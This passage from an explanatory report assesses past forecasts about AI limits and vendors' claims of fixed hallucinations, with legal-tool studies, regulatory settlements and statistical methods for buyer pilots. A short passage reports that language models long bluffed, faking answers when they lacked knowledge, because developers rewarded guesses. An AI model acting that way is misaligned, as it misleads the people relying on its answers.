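Chollet has always presented the ARC tests as a way to find what people can do easily and machines can't. Replacing a test once machines solve it serves that purpose, though a critic could accuse him of moving the goalposts. Someone who hears that "AI fails the ARC test" therefore needs to know which version was used and in which month.

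### Do tools and written reasoning vindicate the sceptics?

Sceptics often reply that the later successes came from something other than a plain language model. Kambhampati limited his claim to language models "by themselves", and his group calls o1 a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from the models he had criticised. GPT-4o's score of 5% on ARC likewise supports Chollet's view that larger models trained in the old way would not be enough.

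The reply is a fair account of the history, since o1 and o3 did depend on a new kind of training, but it is weaker as a defence of the forecast. A reasoning model is still a neural network that writes one token at a time, and the network itself writes out the steps. A calculator or a planning program is a clearer case of outside help.

For a buyer, the distinction usually matters less than whether the product does the job, but it becomes important when the help is missing from the version they will receive or costs too much. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1 cost about $42 per 100 Blocksworld problems, while a conventional planning program solved all of them in a fraction of a second each. A haulage firm that plans hundreds of routes a day might do better with ordinary route-planning software, using a language model only to convert dispatchers' requests into a form the software can read.

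Kambhampati recommended a similar approach in his paper, despite its discouraging title. The language model proposes plans, and a separate program checks them and sends back any errors until a plan passes. Miranda similarly suggests, in discussing compounding errors, that the useful comparison is between models with and without a checker. Kambhampati underestimated what later models would do alone, but a firm that followed his design in 2024 would have got a more reliable system than a firm that trusted the model's plans without checking them.

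The distinction also matters when no program can check the answer. A program can confirm that a delivery route visits every address, but not that a reorganisation plan will keep the staff happy, so a buyer can infer little about how well a model plans reorganisations from its success with routes.

### Promises that hallucination would soon be gone

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations "will be largely eliminated by 2025". The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in India that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the problem could be solved by having models look up every answer before replying.

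Suleyman was wrong. In November 2025, the best models on the AA-Omniscience benchmark gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, and researchers were still putting invented citations into their papers. Altman was right only about the improvement. More than two years after he spoke, his own company published a paper on why language models hallucinate. Search has helped, as Huang expected, but a product that uses it can still find an outdated document or misreport the right one.

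Sceptics also overreached that summer. In August 2023, Bender told the Associated Press of chatbots' false statements, "This isn't fixable." If she meant that no chatbot would ever stop making them entirely, she may well be right. But leading models now seldom invent citations in the test where GPT-3.5 invented more than half, and some abstain on most questions they can't answer, so a hospital that took her remark as a forecast of error rates would have been badly misled.

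The warning that held up best came from Marcus and Davis in 2020. They quoted their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and said that "when it doesn't know something, it will just fake it". The warning described a behavior rather than a missing piece of knowledge. Models kept faking answers for years, even as they grew larger and their knowledge grew enormously, because developers kept rewarding guesses.

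Davis and Marcus were also right in 2022 that a model may lose an ability from one version to the next, because nobody tries to preserve every correct answer. This happened in the trivial case of the frogs on the log, and more seriously in code, where Santos de Moura and colleagues found security flaws more often in the output of the newest commercial models.

### The wider record of forecasts

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat a confident "never" that turned out to be wrong and forget dull forecasts that came true. The hits and misses above are therefore weak evidence of how well sceptics or company leaders predict in general. Forecasts recorded in advance and later scored as a group are better evidence.

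Todd, a writer who has followed AI forecasts closely, compared the predictions of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, some of which were far too low:

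| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

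Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had been one of the few to predict such progress, in July 2025, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Someone who is right about whether chatbots bluff can therefore still be wrong about what AI will do in mathematics.

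Todd's explanation for his low forecasts applies to anyone reading a benchmark. Progress has been steady on a scale where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A product that goes from 2% to 4% on a difficult task may therefore be improving quickly, even though it looks hopeless.

Forecasters do better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a math test, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated the score by 20 points.

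The annual State of AI Report has a longer record: each edition makes about ten checkable predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The predictions are chosen to be interesting, so they should fail fairly often. The report grades itself, but it can't leave out the failures because the predictions are already published. Even when looking only one year ahead, specialists who follow the field full time were fully right about half the time.

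Some forecasts of slow change have been correct. Like most forecasters, Todd expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't had one. A forecaster can expect AI to learn a task quickly and still expect companies to take years to reorganise around it.

### What separated the good predictions from the bad ones?

The table scores the best-known predictions on the words their authors used.

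| Prediction | Score | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2019: no existing technique can handle ARC | Right when made | About five years |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: "three plus five" is beyond any pure language model | Wrong | GPT-3 could already do such sums |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020: more data will not make models trustworthy | Mostly right | Over five years, though post-training has reduced bluffing |
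| LeCun, 2022: no text-trained model will know that objects move with a table | Wrong | About 14 months |
| Davis and Marcus, 2022: a new version may lose an ability | Right | Still stands |
| LeCun, 2023: compounding errors doom autoregressive models | Wrong where the system can correct itself | Still applies to irreversible steps |
| Dziri and colleagues, 2023: accuracy can decay rapidly on longer calculations | Right for the models tested | About 16 months for multiplication |
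| Suleyman, 2023: hallucination largely eliminated by 2025 | Wrong | Missed its deadline |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: language models can't plan by themselves | Wrong if reasoning models count as language models | Seven months for short problems |
| Apple, 2025: reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity | Partly an error in the test | Five months for the Tower of Hanoi, with voting |

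The predictions that failed fastest were claims that models would never manage a particular example. A single example is the easiest thing for a developer to fix, and sometimes the next model has already learned it. Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* criticised such claims in 2024. Its columnist had often heard sceptics name a simple task that models would never do, and a model then did it years or even months later. The column also criticised enthusiasts for extending lines on a graph as if they knew where those lines led.

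Even predictions backed by serious arguments became outdated. LeCun, Dziri and Kambhampati each made an argument about one way of using a model. Those arguments no longer applied to the systems people were using once developers changed the training, let the model write out its steps or added a checker. A buyer who reads such an argument can ask what change would make it fail, and whether any vendor already sells a product with that change.

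Most of the limits that AI quickly overcame involved answers a program can check, such as products of two numbers, block stacks and grid puzzles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

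Difficulty alone can't explain that, because in the same year AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which are surely harder than writing an acceptable paper. A proof is either valid or not, but a good research paper also needs a worthwhile question and a sense of which results matter, and no program can grade those qualities.

The evidence for the gap is still limited. Reviewers at leading conferences also reject most papers written by people, and Kapoor and colleagues call these first results, which they plan to repeat with better models. Their finding fits the Stanford retest, in which failures of judgement lasted longer than failures of skill. A company buying a tool to reconcile invoices can expect faster improvement than one buying a tool to write its strategy.

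Vendors' promises need a different correction. Todd found that when company leaders expected something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. If a sales team promises in January that its agent will process refunds reliably by July, the buyer should plan for that to happen between that July and the next. This rule comes from a period of rapid progress, much of it on tasks with checkable answers, so even 18 months may be too short for a promise about tone, tact or judgement.

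## How can a buyer check a claim that a limitation has been fixed?

A buyer can test a claim that a fault has been fixed in the current product, but not a promise about a future one. Legal research tools are a well-documented example, because vendors made strong claims about them and outside researchers then measured their performance.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and early 2024, vendors told lawyers that retrieval had largely solved hallucination in their tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". Neither company gave clear evidence for its claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

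The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct. The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it declined the question or gave no source for its main claims. A separate marker, who had seen only the written rules, agreed with the original marks on 85% of a sample.

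| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search, so retrieval probably helped. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate, but Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of its answers incomplete and hallucinated in nearly half of the rest.

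LexisNexis's slogan was true only in a narrow sense. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case that a different judge had decided. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that "linked" meant a user could open the reference and review it.

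Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not meant to do. The company had refused their three requests for access to the Westlaw product. It granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw product then had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a company post that Thomson Reuters' own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the study included kinds they rarely or never ask the tool.

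The same product was 42% accurate in one test and about 90% in another. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose demanding questions and say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Dahn's post doesn't include the company's questions, so a reader can't judge how hard they were. A law firm can't tell from either number how often the tool would be wrong on the firm's own work.

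### What newer tests found

Later tests have produced equally conflicting results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four products in July 2025 on 200 research questions supplied by law firms. When the products gave an answer, three specialist legal tools were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. All four beat lawyers working without AI on a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation.

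Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in those results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be higher, on average, than the scores of all the vendors tested. A buyer can ask each vendor whether it has ever withdrawn from an independent test and, if so, what it scored.

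In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions it should have. Lexis+ AI also gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions when asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Its accuracy on those questions was 83% with three states and 66% with fifty.

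The answer key in this test, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled over several months, contained many mistakes. A research tool that some of the paper's authors had helped build seemed to report 181 provisions that did not exist, but 135 of them were real laws that the lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised the tool's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers checked the commercial tools' apparent errors on only three questions, and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis's 8 were correct. The commercial tools' scores are therefore probably somewhat too low, though a full check would be unlikely to raise Westlaw's much.

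*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. A buyer can use such studies to learn which kinds of error to look for, but needs to run its own test to estimate how often those errors occur.

### When regulators question an advertised number

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised that its rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and that "severe" ones were rarer than one in 100,000. Both limits equal one in 100,000, and a hospital would need definitions of "critical" and "severe" to interpret them.

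In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over these claims, which the office called "likely inaccurate". It requires Pieces to explain clearly what its advertised measures mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) adds that Pieces must disclose known risks of its products and avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. The terms run for five years, though Texas can end them after one. Pieces paid no money in the settlement. It denied any wrongdoing to HIPAA Journal and said it believed it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

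In a later case, a tool for detecting AI-written text worked much better on one kind of text than on another. Its seller, Workado, advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained the model only for academic writing but marketed the tool for general use. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may advertise its detectors' accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence.

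Buyers should not count on regulators to check vendors' claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (August 2026) wrote that the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, while still pursuing companies that make false statements about it. Such cases usually begin after customers have bought the product. Before signing, a buyer can ask the vendor for the same evidence a regulator would request.

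### What exactly did the vendor fix?

The first thing to establish is what the vendor changed, because each kind of change can leave a different gap.

| What changed | What could still go wrong | What to add to the test |
|---|---|---|
| The product layer, for example by adding search | The fault may return when the search finds nothing, or when the buyer's version lacks the feature | Questions that no document answers, put through the interface staff will use |
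| The post-training | The fix may cover only cases like those in training, and may make something else worse | New wordings, unfamiliar material, and tasks the old version did well |
| The network, usually as part of a new model | Any behaviour may have changed | The whole pilot again |
| Only the test or the definition | The product is no better than before | The old version on the new test |

The vendor should also name the tasks and the exact version it tested, and say how often that version declined to answer. Without these details, a falling error rate may mean very little. Suppose a tool gets 5% of 40 routine questions wrong and 30% of 60 hard ones, for a total of 20 wrong answers in 100. The table shows three ways to halve that number.

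| Situation | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New version that declines half the questions at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Old version, on a test with 80 routine and 20 hard questions | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Better version, on the original questions | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A buyer can recognize the case in the second row from the number of questions the model declined. But the last two rows are identical, so a buyer can't distinguish a real improvement from an easier test using any summary of the new results. To find out which it is, the vendor or the buyer has to run the old version of the model on the new questions.

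Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer matters as much. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight systems built for research rather than for sale. One of them, based on GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law. Its sources did not support 1.5% of its claims. But an average answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Counting only claims that the sources contradicted lowers the figures to 0.9% of claims and 11% of answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 0.9% error rate while its customers found an unsupported claim in one in five answers. Someone who relies on whole answers should ask for the rate per answer.

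### How many trials does a claim need?

If a product's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without an error would be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher.

If a model makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A sales demonstration with 20 correct answers out of 20 therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 15%. The limit is the error rate *p* at which the chance of *n* correct answers in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

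Pilots usually turn up some errors, and each one raises the limit.

| Errors found | True rate is probably below | Trials needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | about 775 |

By this rule, confirming a severe error rate of under one in 100,000, like the one Pieces claimed, would take about 300,000 notes without a severe error. If a nurse spent two minutes checking each note, the work would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one person. No hospital could do that in a pilot, so the hospital would have to ask the company how it arrived at the figure.

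A small pilot can still cast serious doubt on such a claim. If only one note in 100,000 contained a severe error, a hospital that checked 1,000 notes would have about a 1% chance of finding any, so finding one would be good reason to distrust the claimed rate.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, so 100 questions in three wordings each do not count as 300 trials. It also assumes that the people marking the answers notice every error. If they miss half of the errors, 300 apparently clean trials support only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. The result applies only to the version tested and to questions like those in the test.

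### A pilot with the buyer's own questions

Suppose a pension administrator uses a chatbot that answers staff questions about its scheme rules. The vendor says that a new version no longer invents rules. The administrator could test this as follows:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from last year's enquiries, and have experienced staff write down the correct answers and the rules that support them.
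2. Prepare two smaller sets, one of questions with a false assumption and one of questions that the rules don't answer, and report their results separately.
3. Before seeing any answers, decide what counts as a minor or a serious error, and what each costs.
4. Put every question to the old and the new version through the product that staff will use.
5. Remove anything that identifies the version, then have two people mark each answer and a third settle disagreements.
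6. Ask 100 of the questions again in two other wordings, and count how often the answer changes in substance.

Vals AI used much the same method. No vendor saw the questions in advance, each product received every question at least three times, and at least two people marked each answer without knowing which product had produced it. The set of questions with false assumptions is worth including because earlier results conflict. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools they tested were most accurate on such questions, while Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates.

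In this example, a question the model declines to answer costs $10, because an employee has to look up the answer. A minor error costs $50 to correct, and a serious one, such as a wrong payment, costs $1,500.

| Result for 400 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 332 | 312 |
| Declined | 20 | 70 |
| Minor errors | 40 | 10 |
| Serious errors | 8 | 8 |
| Share wrong | 12% | 4.5% |
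| Total cost | $14,200 | $13,200 |

The vendor could truthfully say that errors fell by more than 60%, but the cost fell by only 7% because the new version made just as many serious errors. Neither version is worth using as it stands, because having staff answer all 400 questions would cost less, at $4,000, if they made no serious errors themselves.

The administrator then notices that all eight of the new version's serious errors were on questions about transfers to other schemes, which made up 60 of the 400 questions. The chatbot got the other 52 transfer questions right. Having staff handle all 60 would cost $600, and the chatbot's declined questions and minor errors on the other questions would add $1,200. The total would then be $1,800, less than half the cost of using staff alone.

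That saving is still uncertain. The chatbot made no serious errors on the remaining 340 questions, but by the 3/*n* rule its true rate could be close to three in 340, or 0.9%. Three serious errors would add $4,500 and make the chatbot more expensive than the staff. The administrator also needs to test the rule about transfers on new questions, because it chose that rule after seeing the results. If the chatbot answers about 700 non-transfer questions without a serious error, the administrator can be 95% confident that the chatbot costs less.

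When a buyer compares two versions of a model on the same questions, only the questions where their results differ matter. Suppose 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of five. A rough test is whether the gain exceeds twice the square root of the number of changed answers, which is more than chance would usually produce. Here 35 answers changed, so the threshold is about 12, and a gain of five could easily be chance.

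A pilot can also go wrong because of the buyer's own mistakes. The errors in the Labor Department's answer key show why staff should check apparent mistakes against the source, and just as carefully for every product they compare. Testing software can also record failures that didn't happen. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) first reported that two companies' models were inaccessible, then withdrew the finding. The most likely explanation was that Sarkar's software had recorded any reply slower than 60 seconds as a failed connection.

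Sarkar also checked how much a ranking of eight models, based on at most 22 prompts each, depended on the choice of prompts. When Sarkar repeatedly redrew the prompts at random from the same set, the worst model came last 99% of the time, but the top model came first only 68% of the time. A small pilot may therefore be enough to rule out a bad product but not to choose between two good ones.

Staff have to send the pilot questions to the vendor's product, so the vendor may see them. The administrator should hold back some questions for the next test, and the contract should forbid the vendor from training on the rest.

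### Contract terms that fit the cause

The source of a failure helps to show which terms are worth negotiating.

| Source of the failure | Prospect of a fix | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or statistical limit | None for the limit itself, though a document may supply a missing fact | A person checks the affected answers, or the contract excludes the task. The product must decline when it has no source |
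| Architectural limit | A tool or a reasoning mode may get round it | The contract names the tool or mode and guarantees it in the version supplied |
| Training choice | Possible with a later model, if the vendor has a reason to fix it | A short term or a break clause, the right to move to newer models, and a repeat test before each move |
| Product choice | Quick, if the vendor is willing | The setting is written into the contract, with a deadline for any fix and notice before any change |

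A one-year contract makes sense when a fix is likely, because the buyer can then switch to whichever vendor delivers it first. Buyers can use the record of earlier weaknesses to make a first estimate of how likely a fix is. If the failure will last, a short contract gains the buyer little, and the money is better spent on people to check the work. The price comparison should include the cost of checking from the start, because a cheap product that needs a lot of checking may cost more overall than an expensive one.

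If the vendor promises an error rate, the contract should define what counts as an error, say whether the rate is per claim, per answer or per question, and limit the share of questions the system may decline. The buyer can attach its own pilot as the agreed test, and should make sure it has the right to run it. LexisNexis's terms of use, for example, prohibited automated access when Magesh and colleagues did their study, so they had to enter every question by hand. A buyer about to sign a large contract can negotiate such terms more easily than a university can.

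US federal agencies have similar guidance. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs them to test proposed AI products where practicable. It also calls for contracts that let agencies monitor performance regularly and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

### When the tested version disappears

A clause that fixes the model version protects a customer only while the vendor still offers that version. Sarkar ran the experiments through a single hosting provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, the provider had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, in two batches on 16 June and 15 July. These included four of the eight models in the main ranking, so nobody could repeat the study as designed.

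Other providers may keep models available longer. The eight ranked models were also open, so a company with suitable hardware could keep a copy and run it after the provider dropped the model. If a model is closed, the customer depends on the vendor to keep it available.

A contract should therefore state how long the vendor will keep the approved version available and how much notice it will give before withdrawing it. If the pilot takes six weeks, 30 days' notice is too short. Ninety days would leave time to run the pilot on the replacement, provided both versions stay available during that period. If the replacement fails the agreed test, the customer should be able to leave without penalty.

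The model can also change without a new name. Sarkar could request a model by name but could not verify that the provider was running it. A customer can ask the vendor to record a version number with every answer, and can ask the product the same 50 questions each week. Some answers will vary even if the model hasn't changed, so the customer should first measure the normal variation by asking the full set several times in the week it approves the product. Saving those answers lets the customer compare them with a new version's answers even after the vendor has withdrawn the old version.
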